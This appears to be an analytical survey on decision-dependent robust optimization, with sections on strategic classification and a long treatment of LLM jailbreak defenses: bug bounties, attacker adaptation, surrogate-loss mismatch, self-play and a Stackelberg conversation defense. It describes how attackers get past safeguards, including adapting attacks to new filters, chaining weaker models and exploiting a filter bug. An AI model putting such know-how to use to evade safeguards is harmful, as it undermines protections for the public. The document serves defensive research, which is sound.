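The simplest estimates come from what happened after earlier decisions. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* suggests using past decisions or, where possible, trying out several decisions, collecting data under each and extrapolating to the rest. Data from past decisions can mislead because defenders rarely make them at random. If a bank adds checks whenever fraud is rising, its data will link more checks with more fraud, even if the checks work well.

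Randomized trials avoid this problem, but they need enough data. Suppose 40 of 50 attackers succeed against the current system, and 20 of another 50 succeed against the protected one. The estimated reduction is 50%, which is above the break-even point of 40%. But the usual 95% interval runs from about 28% to 65%, so it is still unclear whether protection is worth its price. With 500 attackers in each group and the same success rates, the interval narrows to between 44% and 55%, and buying protection is clearly right. The interval accounts only for chance variation, though. Attackers who have had months to study a protection may do better against it than those who first met it in a trial.

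A defender with many possible measures also needs many trials. Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, describe the problem for a simple model where the average of the data moves in proportion to the decision:

$$\mu(x) = \mu_0 + A x.$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the average when the defender does nothing, and the matrix $A$ contains the effects to be estimated. Each trial of a new combination of measures adds one equation about $A$. With ten measures, the defender needs a baseline and ten trials of linearly independent combinations to determine $A$, even without sampling error. If two measures interact, as two overlapping filters do, the defender also has to try them together.

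With fewer trials, many matrices fit the data equally well. A standard choice is the smallest, which amounts to assuming that anything untried has no effect. In one of Xue and Sun's credit-scoring experiments, the trials covered two of nine pieces of information about borrowers. The estimate was right for those two but treated the other seven as impossible to manipulate. Assuming no effect is cautious for a protective measure but optimistic for one with harmful side effects, such as the strict password rule that leads people to write their passwords down.

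### Planning for a wrong estimate

Instead of relying on a single estimate, the modeler can plan for a range. Take the general linear set, $Du \le d + \Delta x$, and suppose that each entry of $\Delta$ lies between a known lower and upper limit. If the decisions cannot be negative, the set is largest when every entry is at its upper limit, so the defender can solve

$$\min_{x \in X} \; \max_{u} \{ F(x,u) : Du \le d + \Delta^{\text{high}} x \}.$$

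The result holds for every estimate in the range, and the problem is no harder to solve than before. For a protective measure, this means using the lowest plausible reduction. After the small trial, the defender would assume a 28% reduction, predict a total of 11.2 with protection, and decline to buy it. After the large trial, the defender would assume a 44% reduction, predict a total of 9.6, and buy the protection.

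When a defense has many parts, it can be too cautious to assume that all of them will underperform at once. Suppose the attacker can do one unit of harm, worth 10, to each of five targets, and the defender can protect each target for 4. Protection is estimated to reduce the harm by 80%, but the reduction could be as low as 20%. If all five measures may underperform, buying them all could lead to a total cost of 60, so the defender buys none and loses 50. If at most one can underperform, buying them all leads to a total cost of at most $4 \times 6 + 12 = 36$. This approach applies budgeted uncertainty to the estimates themselves. It requires a reason to believe that the failures won't coincide, which the defender would no longer have if the attacker found a weakness shared by all five measures.

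A fixed outer set provides a fallback in case the range is wrong too. Let $\bar U$ contain everything the attacker could do if the defender's measures had no effect. Planning only with $\bar U$ would never justify protection, because it gives protection no credit. But the defender can use it to set a limit $\tau$ on the loss if the estimates fail completely:

$$\min_{x \in X} \; \max_{u \in U(x)} F(x,u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{u \in \bar U} F(x,u) \le \tau.$$

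In the one-target example, the total loss is 14 if protection does nothing. The added constraint therefore allows a defender who could survive a loss of 14 to buy protection based on the 80% estimate, but not one who could survive only 12. It is an ordinary robust constraint, so it needs no new solution methods.

### Estimates that leave the adversary no options

Extrapolation can also produce an empty uncertainty set. Suppose that in trials a filter lowers a cap from 1 to 0.7 at its first level of strictness and to 0.4 at its second. A straight line through these points gives $-0.2$ at the fourth level. Every robust constraint then holds trivially because the set is empty, as with the pair of filters that pushed a cap below zero, and a solver may select the fourth level for that reason alone.

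Much of the theory assumes this away. Nohadani and Sharma's penalty version requires a nonempty set, and Rahimian and Mehrotra make the same assumption, although they also describe how to cut off decisions that violate it. For a linear set, a modeler can enforce it directly by adding a copy $v$ of the adversary's variables to the defender's problem and requiring

$$Dv \le d + \Delta x.$$

The solver can then choose only decisions that leave at least one possible $v$. This excludes the fourth level of the filter but still allows the third, where the straight line gives an implausibly low cap of 0.1. The restriction also excludes no decisions if the set always contains the option of not attacking.

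A better test uses attacks that are known to work. An attack that testers have used to break through the strictest filter should belong to $U(x)$ at every level of strictness. If the estimated set omits it at any level, the modeler should correct the estimate instead of excluding the decision, because the strict filter may still be a good choice once the set is accurate. When the set is defined by a single cap, a floor on that cap based on such tests is often enough.

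### An application to college admissions

*Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) combines a decision-dependent uncertainty set with a model of people who respond in their own interests. Strategic classification is the problem of sorting people who can alter the data about themselves at a cost. In the main example, a college scores applicants on their SAT results (a standardized admissions test) and extracurricular activities. Rejected applicants may pay for coaching or add activities to be admitted. The weights the college uses this year also affect the market for coaching, and therefore how much it will cost next year's applicants to game the system.

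Write $x$ for this year's weights, $u$ for the numbers that determine next year's gaming costs, and $y$ for next year's weights. The college solves

$$\min_{x} \; \Big\{ R_0(x) + \max_{u \in U(x)} \; \min_{y} \; R_u(y) \Big\},$$

where $R_0$ is this year's loss at known gaming costs and $R_u$ is next year's loss at the costs given by $u$. The college learns those costs before it chooses $y$. The order of moves is the same as in the defender-attacker-defender model, but the applicants are not hostile. Each of them games the system only if it turns a rejection into an admission and costs less than admission is worth. The worst case concerns only the costs they face.

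An applicant with features $a$ and label $\ell$ (1 if qualified, $-1$ if not) adds

$$\max\{0,\; 1 - \ell\,(x^\top a + g)\}$$

to the loss, where $g$ is the largest increase in score that would be worth paying for. The college therefore judges its weights by the scores that applicants could reach, not by their unaltered records.

The uncertainty set for next year's costs is

$$0.9u_1 + 0.3u_2 \le 0.5 + 1.5x_1 + 0.9x_2, \qquad 0.3u_1 + 0.6u_2 \le 0.5 + 0.6x_1 + 1.5x_2,$$

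with $u_1$ for the SAT, $u_2$ for activities and neither below zero. Next year's cost of raising a feature is this year's cost divided by its $u$, so $u_1 = 2$ would halve the cost of raising an SAT score. Larger weights loosen both limits and allow gaming to become cheaper.

This problem takes too long to solve directly, so Alhanouti and colleagues replace $g$ with a simpler upper bound, which contains the product of the largest weight and a measure of how easy gaming is. The bound overstates gaming, which raises the loss for unqualified applicants but lowers it for qualified ones. The total loss can therefore err in either direction, and the solution loses its worst-case guarantee. They then replace the product with McCormick's inequalities, write the rest as linear constraints and apply Zeng and Wang's version of column-and-constraint generation.

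The approximate solution's two-year loss was on average 24.5% higher than that of the best solution from a brute-force search. It took 12 seconds to compute, while the search took almost five hours. The gap varied from 8% to 44% depending on the bounds the modeler supplied for McCormick's inequalities, and either tightening or loosening the bounds could widen the gap. Keeping the first year's loss exact reduced the average gap to 10.75% and added only about three seconds.

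For their test data, Alhanouti and colleagues generated 10,000 applicants from published distributions of SAT scores and activity counts. An applicant counts as qualified if a weighted sum, 85% SAT and 15% activities, exceeds a threshold based on an SAT score of 1210 and four to five activities. The weights come from a survey of what colleges consider important. They randomly flipped some labels near the threshold to imitate the ambiguity of real admissions.

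They compared their rule, which accounts for the dependence, with one that ignores it and minimizes the first year's loss. Both rules allowed new weights in the second year. The table gives averages per 100 applicants over 25 test samples of 100, with ten draws of the second-year costs for each.

| | Year 1, aware | Year 1, unaware | Year 2, aware | Year 2, unaware | Total, aware | Total, unaware |
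|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 26.80 | 25.92 | 7.43 | 23.74 | 34.23 | 49.66 |
| Gamed the system | 37.00 | 33.84 | 2.50 | 18.33 | 39.50 | 52.17 |
| Qualified applicants who gamed | 23.52 | 9.12 | 0.18 | 1.84 | 23.70 | 10.96 |
| Unqualified applicants who gamed | 13.44 | 24.64 | 2.30 | 16.46 | 15.74 | 41.10 |

The aware rule made slightly more mistakes than the unaware rule in the first year, by a margin smaller than the sampling error, and far fewer in the second. It achieved this by choosing weights that led to a smaller uncertainty set and therefore higher gaming costs. Qualified applicants bore some of these costs, which the count of misclassified applicants leaves out. In the first year, about 24 per 100 applicants were qualified people who had to game the system to get in, compared with 9 under the unaware rule.

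### What the admissions test assumes about the dependence

The real data describe applicants' records, not how gaming costs respond to admissions rules, so Alhanouti and colleagues chose the numbers in the uncertainty set themselves, reasoning that each weight should affect its own feature more than the other. They suggest that a real user could rely on experts or data about earlier policy changes. They also drew the second-year costs in the test from the modeled set, so the aware rule had the correct dependence by construction. The results therefore show how much a college can lose by ignoring a dependence it could have known.

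The appendices test gaming costs that interact across features, an uncertainty set in which larger weights raise gaming costs, ten features instead of two, and fully synthetic data. The aware rule had the lower total loss every time, but in each case it was still given the parameters used in the test.

The published averages allow a rough check. If gaming costs did not depend on the first year's weights, both rules would have the same second-year results, and the aware rule would be left with only its first-year disadvantage. The last column of the table, calculated from these averages, gives the share of the second-year gain that would have to be real for the aware rule to break even over two years.

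| Test | Extra first-year mistakes per 100 | Second-year mistakes avoided per 100 | Share needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 0.88 | 16.31 | 5% |
| Interacting costs | 2.64 | 19.10 | 14% |
| Interacting costs, larger weights make gaming more expensive | 1.92 | 28.59 | 7% |
| Ten features | 11.90 | 21.12 | 56% |
| Synthetic data, two features | 2.56 | 38.70 | 7% |

In four of the five tests, the college loses so little in the first year through awareness that it would end up better off even if the model badly exaggerated the dependence. With ten features, the college is better off only if the dependence delivers more than half of its predicted benefit. This requirement is stricter than in the protection example, where the reduction had to be 40%, half of the 80% the model predicted.

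This calculation covers a dependence that is weaker than expected, but not one with the wrong sign, and the sign is uncertain here. Alhanouti and colleagues motivate their model with colleges that made the SAT optional, after which demand and prices for test preparation fell. Putting less weight on the test made gaming it cheaper. The main experiment assumes the opposite, that less weight makes gaming more expensive. If the SAT example is closer to the truth, a college that relied on the main experiment's assumption would lower its weights to deter gaming but encourage it instead. Training the rule under one assumption and testing it under the other would show how much damage this does, without requiring new data.

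Halving both weights also shrinks the uncertainty set, even though it leaves every admission decision the same. As the model is written, the college admits an applicant if the weighted sum of the features is at least zero, and halving the weights doesn't change the sign of that sum. With weights of 0.85 and 0.15, the largest SAT increase that next year's applicants might find worthwhile is 2.45 standard deviations. With half those weights, it is 1.55. The loss function discourages very small weights because it penalizes scores close to zero, but part of the aware rule's advantage could still come from the scale of its weights alone. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 would remove this possibility.

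### Known costs, unknown costs and data that shift

Early work on strategic classification, such as a 2016 paper by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, assumed that both sides have full information, including the cost of gaming the classifier. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, study a decision maker who must commit to one rule without knowing those costs. They prove that for a broad class of costs, even a small error in estimating them can reduce a classifier to trivial accuracy in the worst case.

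A simple example shows how a small error can do so much damage. Suppose all unqualified applicants score 50, all qualified ones score 60, and the college believes that gaming can add up to 20 points. It sets the bar at 70.5, barely out of reach for the unqualified, to spare qualified applicants unnecessary gaming. If gaming can actually add 21 points, every applicant can get in. A bar of 75 would separate the two groups whenever gaming can add at least 15 but less than 25 points.

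Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's remedy follows the same logic. They choose the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss over a fixed set of possible costs. Alhanouti and colleagues let that set depend on an earlier decision. In 2025, Sommer and colleagues had already modeled how a classifier changes the market for gaming services, but they treated the effect as immediate and predictable.

Performative prediction is a broader framework for models that change the data they later encounter. Perdomo and colleagues introduced it in 2020, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work since. In this framework, a distribution map gives the distribution of data that would result from deploying each model. Gaming is one possible cause of the change, but the data can also change when nobody wants to mislead the model. For example, a navigation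 system that sends every driver down the fastest road makes that road slow.

The framework has two kinds of solution. A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining it on those data changes nothing. An optimal model has the lowest loss, counting its effect on the data. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that retraining usually finds a stable model quickly if the data respond smoothly enough, while finding an optimal one generally requires knowing the entire distribution map.

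Suppose a filter of strictness $x$, between 0 and 1, faces a volume $v$ of attacks. The total cost is

$$x^2 + 2v(1-x),$$

where the first part is the burden on ordinary users and the second is the harm from attacks that get through. For a given volume, the best strictness is $x = v$. If stricter filters discourage attackers, so that $v = 1 - 0.8x$, repeated retraining swings between strict and lenient settings before it settles at 0.56, with a cost of 0.80. The optimal strictness is 0.69, with a cost of 0.75, because it takes the deterrent effect into account.

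But retraining does not require an estimate of that effect. If deterrence is much weaker than assumed, with $v = 1 - 0.1x$, a defender who chose 0.69 based on the stronger effect has a loss of 1.05, while one who retrains settles at 0.91 and has a loss of 0.99. Retraining is therefore a reasonable fallback when the defender can adjust often and survive the mistakes made along the way. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld point out that in many areas, particularly public policy, repeated deployment is impossible or even one bad round is unacceptable.

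Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, show that planning with a partly wrong model of the response can work much better than using methods that assume nothing about the response and learn very slowly, as long as the model is not too far off.

Xue and Sun protect against errors in the estimated distribution map by considering every distribution within a given distance of the one predicted for each decision. If the true distribution for each decision is within that distance, the worst-case loss over these distributions is an upper limit on the true loss.

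One test used a credit-scoring model for borrowers who could alter three of nine features. The model was trained for an assumed strength of response, and the true strength was then varied around it. Planning for a wider range made performance more even across the possible true strengths. The robust model could improve the worst case more when the assumed strength might be far off, but planning for too wide a range made it overly cautious. In the experiment with only two trials, the ordinary model did better when its assumption about the seven untried features was correct, and the robust model did better when the error in that assumption was moderate or large.

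To choose the width, Xue and Sun suggest listing the response models that the user wants to withstand and widening the range until it covers them at the resulting decision. Another option is to compare several widths on a small sample from the setting where the model will be used. The first method depends on which response models the user thinks to list. Xue and Sun also measure distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which lets the probabilities of existing outcomes change but does not add new ones. The modeler therefore still has to identify the possible attacks before estimating how a defense affects them, as with a fixed list of scenarios.

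## How jailbreak attackers adapt, and how current defenses model them

A model of a jailbreak attacker has to fit the evidence on how much effort attacks take and how that effort changes when developers add safeguards. Most public evidence comes from AI developers, the testers they hire and the UK AI Security Institute. All of them attack with permission, so they may differ from real attackers in skill, patience and aims.

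### What bug bounties have found

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for the flaws they find. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran it to test its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained on artificial examples of permitted and forbidden content. The company invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. The test had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

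Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives, and nobody got more than six answers with a similar level of detail. A software error let participants see some text after the filter flagged it, which made one report look like a complete success at first. A modeler who considers only the filter would leave attacks that depend on such errors out of $U(x)$.

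The bounty tested a prototype that refused many more harmless requests than later versions. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computation. It refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without filters. The thousands of hours of human testing were therefore done on a different system from the one with the small increase in refusals.

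Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four later systems using eight questions. They count a jailbreak as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. In the table, a universal jailbreak is one that gets answers this detailed to all eight.

| System | Queries by testers | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Relative computing cost | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
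|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first, stronger filter for flagged cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Same, with a first stage that reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The rate of high-risk jailbreaks per query fell by 73% from the first system to the last, but the last system's rate is based on a single success in 198,000 queries. At the first system's rate, that many queries would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and rewards changed. An improvement is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

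Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the last system without finding a universal jailbreak. If discoveries came at a steady rate, that result would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one discovery per 580 hours. An average over all participants is also weak evidence about the most skilled ones. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

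The last system also used by far the least compute. A model in which the attacker's options shrink as the defender uses more compute would therefore rank these systems in the wrong order.

### What determines the effort

The UK AI Security Institute found a 40-fold increase in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models, from the first to the second, partly because its testers used an already public vulnerability on the first and had to develop a new attack for the second. Once somebody publishes the new attack, and until the developer fixes the weakness, the next attacker may again need only minutes.

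The effort needed for a jailbreak also depends on what the attacker wants. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different developers took from 30 minutes to five hours. Models whose weights anyone can download are even harder to protect, because attackers can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot fix copies already in circulation.

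These differences seem to come mostly from how much developers invest in safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, a standard measure of model capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. An attacker who would accept any of several models or kinds of help can switch to the least protected one, much as the adversary in the road network moves its budget to another road.

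More recent tests concern help with hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released that June, describes a public bounty with about 100,000 attempts and roughly 1,000 hours of work. Participants found no universal jailbreak and completed only two tasks, both among the simpler ones. However, they attacked an older model with similar but not identical safeguards, and they lacked the access needed for heavy automation.

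Anthropic also built an automated attacker and gave it short hacking tasks to complete with each model's help. It completed 73% of them with Claude Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, from September, describes a revised test in which the attacker can call the model up to 400 times, learns when the safeguards block a request, and can then try something else.

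This test fixes the effort budget and measures how often the attacker succeeds, while the institute's figures hold success roughly constant and measure the effort. A modeler would want the whole curve relating effort to success, but each test gives at most one point on it. Neither test shows how much effort a real attacker would be willing to spend.

### How attackers respond to new safeguards

Defenses that score well on a fixed list of attacks have done much worse against attackers who adapt to them. For example, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message hacking requests that one outside tester made using 30 public jailbreaks. But within a few hours of getting access, the UK AI Security Institute's testers had developed a new jailbreak that worked on such requests. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps of a longer task, but not reliably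 for a complete one. The institute told Anthropic that these results were interim and warned against using the times to compare Fable 5 with other models.

An attack can also survive a change in the safeguards if attackers spend time adapting it. Another team, Trajectory Labs, had a method that worked against an earlier version of the Fable 5 safeguards on one difficult task. Adapting it to the launch version took five days. In a model, the change in safeguards would remove the attack from $U(x)$ only for attackers who cannot spend five days adapting it.

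The Decoder reports that OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after the institute's six-hour universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, but that a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. Davies says that over two years of testing, his team has come up with more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress.

Fable 5 went through a similar cycle in public. Amazon researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated one. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company meanwhile suspended access for everyone on June 12, when the US government imposed export controls, and restored it on July 1. The 99% figure measures protection against one known technique, so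 it does not indicate how long the next one will take to find.

A jailbreak that gets past a safeguard can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on difficult science questions. Accuracy was 74.2% without a jailbreak, 32.3% with one of them and 49% with the other. A safeguard can therefore help even when it fails to block an attack, by forcing the attacker to use methods that make the model less capable. The gap between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers may find others that reduce accuracy less.

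Attackers can also combine a well-protected model with other tools. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and found no universal jailbreak. In four sessions the team obtained a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), but only by also using a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results on their own. If so, Fable 5.1 added little to what the testers could already do, and counting these sessions as full successes would overstate the harm.

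People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes how a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after it launched, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. A draft scale that Anthropic later published rates jailbreaks by how far they take attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain them. The scale adds these into a single score, but a model of the attacker would need to keep the first two, which describe the attacker's payoff, separate from the last two, which describe the effort.

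A model of jailbreak defense must also penalize refusing harmless requests, because otherwise its optimal policy is to refuse everything. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of harmless or low-risk requests that its filters block as a precaution, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

### Training against a fixed set of changes

The simplest way to train a defense against an adaptive attacker is ordinary robust optimization. Let $x$ stand for the adjustable parts of the defense, $q$ for a harmful request, and $U$ for a fixed set of changes that the attacker can make to the request. With $L$ as the training loss, which is high when the model tends to help, the problem is

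$$\min_{x} \; \sum_q \; \max_{u \in U} \; L(x, q, u).$$

Training alternates between finding the most damaging change for each request and adjusting the defense to resist it. Robust Prompt Optimization, a 2024 method, used this idea to choose a short protective text that a developer adds to the user's input.

The attacker can adapt within $U$, so it is harder to defend against than a fixed list of attacks, but as with any fixed uncertainty set, its options do not depend on the defense. Training can make one of the changes allowed by $U$ harmless, but that change stays available to the attacker and is no harder to try.

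The method also depends on how well the developer can solve the inner maximization. Text has too many variations to check exhaustively, so the search used in training misses some attacks. The loss at the end of training is therefore lower than the true worst case, even for attacks in $U$. Dualization, by contrast, still gives a valid upper bound on the damage when it is stopped early.

### When the training loss misleads the attacker

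A second problem comes from the loss. Developers want to reduce the number of harmful requests that get through, but that number changes in jumps, so the usual training methods are unsuitable for it. Developers therefore minimize a surrogate loss, a smooth quantity that tends to be high when the defense fails. In the zero-sum version, the attacker maximizes the same surrogate.

Suppose a filter sorts requests into "weapons", "medicine" and "other", and blocks a request only if "weapons" gets the highest probability. For a request about weapons, a common surrogate loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the filter assigns to "weapons". The attacker can choose between two wordings.

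| Wording | Weapons | Medicine | Other | Surrogate loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 35% | 33% | 32% | 1.05 | Blocked |
| Second | 45% | 50% | 5% | 0.80 | Gets through |

A zero-sum attacker chooses the first wording because it has the higher loss, but the filter blocks it. Training then targets this blocked wording, while the second one still gets through. Someone testing the filter with the same attacker would conclude that it had stopped the worst attack.

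The surrogate is still a sensible target for the defender. The filter can make a mistake only if the correct label has a probability of at most 50%, which means a loss of at least 0.69. Pushing the loss below 0.69 for every wording would therefore rule out mistakes. The implication does not run the other way, since a high loss doesn't guarantee a mistake, and so the surrogate is a poor target for the attacker. (With only two labels the problem would disappear, because the wording with the highest loss would then also be the one most likely to get through.)

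Robey and colleagues made this argument for image classifiers in 2023 and proposed giving the two sides different objectives. The attacker maximizes the margin $m$, meaning the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one. The defender minimizes the surrogate at the input that the attacker chooses:

$$\min_x \; L(x,u^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u^* \in \arg\max_{u \in U} \; m(x,u).$$

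This is a bilevel program, with $L$ in the role of $F$ and $m$ in the role of $f$. In the example, the margin is −2 percentage points for the first wording and +5 for the second, so the attacker now finds the one that works. The attacker is as hostile as before and has no aims of its own, because the two objectives differ only to give the defender a smooth loss to train on. The set $U$ also stays fixed.

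A similar mismatch can arise in tests of language models, where developers often use an automated judge to decide whether an answer is harmful. If the judge checks only whether the filter let the answer through, an attack that ruins the answer's quality counts as a full success. Cunningham and colleagues partly avoid this by counting an attack as successful only if the answer has at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

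### Training attacker and defender together

In self-play, the attacker is a language model that learns during training, so the developer does not have to write out a set of attacks. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) treats this as a zero-sum game. A reward function scores each prompt-response pair, and the defender is trained to raise the score while the attacker is trained to lower it.

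Its main theoretical result is that if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to every possible prompt is safe according to the reward function. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. A defender that can always respond safely can guarantee a score of at least zero. If some prompt still produced an unsafe response, the attacker would gain by switching to it, so the pair would not be an equilibrium.

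According to the paper, the guarantee is lost if only one side trains. A defender who trains against an unchanging attacker learns to resist the prompts that attacker uses most, and may forget or never learn about others. The paper also includes the caveat that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

The argument also depends on the defender being able to respond safely to every attack at once. Suppose instead that a filter can stop only one of two kinds of attack in any conversation. If it always guards against the first, the attacker uses the second. At equilibrium, each side chooses between the two at random with equal probability, and half of the attacks succeed, so this Nash equilibrium does not guarantee safety. A defender can avoid the problem by refusing every request, but it is then useless, so the theorem is most informative when a defense can be both safe and helpful.

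The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the reward function. If the function scores a harmful response as safe, training does not reward either player for correcting the error, and a real attacker can exploit it after training ends.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) drops the zero-sum assumption because the attacker's and defender's aims are not exactly opposed. Its method, AdvGame, trains a separate model for each role, each with its own reward. In some earlier self-play work, a single model played both roles.

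Suppose a defender loses 10 points for giving harmful help and 1 point for refusing a harmless request. Its safeguards stop 95% of the attacker's best jailbreaks, so it loses 0.5 points per attempt on average. It also always refuses one harmless question by mistake, losing 1 point each time. A zero-sum attacker gains more from that question than from a jailbreak, so it will keep asking it. Training then reduces mistaken refusals without addressing the 5% of jailbreaks that still work. A real attacker gains nothing from a mistaken refusal and would keep looking for jailbreaks. By giving the attacker and defender separate rewards, the developer can train the attacker to keep looking for jailbreaks too, while still penalizing the defender for both kinds of mistake.

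The developer then has to specify the attacker's reward, as in any bilevel program. An attacker who wants usable instructions for one task will search differently from one who wants any response that breaks the rules.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* argues for joint training partly because attack surfaces shift as models change. In the terms used here, the payoff of each prompt shifts. The attacker's options do not depend on the defense, because it can write the same prompts whatever the defender does. But the attacker practiced against that defender, so what it has learned depends on the defense.

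Self-play also has an implicit effort budget, which is the computing time the developer gives the attacker during training. A defense that holds up at the end has resisted that much effort. But the developer sets this budget for practical reasons, and the game doesn't relate it to the hours or money real attackers would spend.

### A Stackelberg game over a conversation

In the methods described so far, the defender chooses a defense before the attack begins. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) instead models the conversation as a Stackelberg game. In each round, the defender accepts, rejects or redirects the current request, and the attacker sees the response before writing the next prompt. The defender is the leader and tries to anticipate how the attacker will follow up.

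A response that looks safe on its own may help the attacker later. For example, redirecting a suspicious request keeps the conversation going and may lead to a jailbreak two rounds later, whereas rejecting it would have ended the attempt. In principle, backward induction solves the game by finding the best move in the last round, then in the round before, and so on to the start.

This solution is less interesting than it sounds, because the defender can get the best possible result by rejecting everything. The game is zero-sum: a jailbreak gives the attacker 1 and the defender −1, and every other outcome gives both players 0. Looking ahead is useful only if the defender can also lose by rejecting. Suppose the defender loses 10 for a jailbreak and 0.1 for rejecting a harmless user. Redirecting a harmless user loses nothing, but redirecting a hostile one always leads to a jailbreak. Redirecting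 is then better than rejecting only if fewer than about 1% of the users who make such a request are hostile. The game includes neither this percentage nor a penalty for rejecting harmless users.

Han and Zhu do not solve the full game, because the number of possible prompts makes that intractable. They look for a local approximate equilibrium instead. Let $v(h)$ be 1 if the conversation $h$ has produced a jailbreak and 0 if not, and let $\bar v(h)$ be the average success of similar prompts that the attacker could have tried. The condition is

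$$\bar v(h) \le v(h) + \varepsilon.$$

When the current prompt has failed, this requires that at most a share $\varepsilon$ of similar prompts succeed. (The condition also holds whenever a jailbreak has already succeeded, a case that Han and Zhu classify separately as a defender error.)

The average success rate over similar prompts is a weak substitute for the attacker's best response. If 2% of similar prompts work, the condition holds with $\varepsilon = 0.02$. But an attacker who tries 100 of them at random has an 87% chance of at least one success, and an attacker who knows which ones work succeeds on the first try. A Stackelberg follower would choose the best prompt available, so the local condition can hold where the defender would lose the full game.

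In practice, the defense keeps a record of prompts that have led to jailbreaks, in the conversation or in its own simulations, and blocks new prompts that closely resemble them. Han and Zhu tested the defense on the language model DeepSeek-V3 with two simulated attackers, one of which used earlier results to guide its search. The table shows the average number of successful jailbreaks over five runs.

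| Rounds | Basic attacker, no defense | Basic attacker, with defense | Guided attacker, no defense | Guided attacker, with defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.6 | 4.2 | 17.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 34.8 | 7.2 | 46.4 | 17.7 |
| 200 | 54.4 | 13.3 | 79.0 | 39.4 |

The defense prevented roughly three quarters of the basic attacker's jailbreaks at every budget, but the share it prevented against the guided attacker fell from 71% at 50 rounds to 50% at 200. If this trend is real, the defense works worst against the attackers who matter most, those with both a good method and time to use it. Results varied too much between runs for five runs to settle this.

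The benefit also varied across models. With 100 rounds and the guided attacker, the defense reduced jailbreaks by 42% on Qwen-Plus, 35% on Gemini-2.5-Flash and 20% on Llama-3.1-70B. The reduction on Llama, from 33.8 to 27.2, is smaller than the typical variation between runs.

Han and Zhu conclude that the defense is highly targeted, because at 200 rounds it blocked only about 19 of the guided attacker's prompts per run. However, the tests included no ordinary users, so they don't measure how many harmless requests the defense would block. The blocked prompts also directly account for at most about 19 of the roughly 40 jailbreaks that disappeared. The rest of the reduction must come from changes in the course of the attacker's search or from differences between runs.

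When this defense blocked a prompt, the simulated attackers moved on to another one, but they did not change their methods to get around the defense. The experiments therefore support only the claim that remembering successful attacks and blocking similar ones hinders an automated search. A human attacker who worked out what the defense was comparing might do much better, but Han and Zhu did not test this.

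Of the approaches described here, this framework comes closest to making the attacker's options depend on the defense. The defender's responses determine which situations the attacker can reach next, because a rejection ends one line of conversation and a redirection opens another. But the attacker always gets the same number of rounds, and a blocked prompt uses one round like any other failed attempt. A safeguard that made each attempt slower or more expensive, or that banned an account after several blocked requests, would have no effect in these experiments.

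## Building and judging a decision-dependent model of a jailbreak attacker

No published work seems to use a decision-dependent uncertainty set to choose safeguards for a language model, though several published models contain parts of the construction below. The construction applies the general theory, and its example uses made-up numbers.

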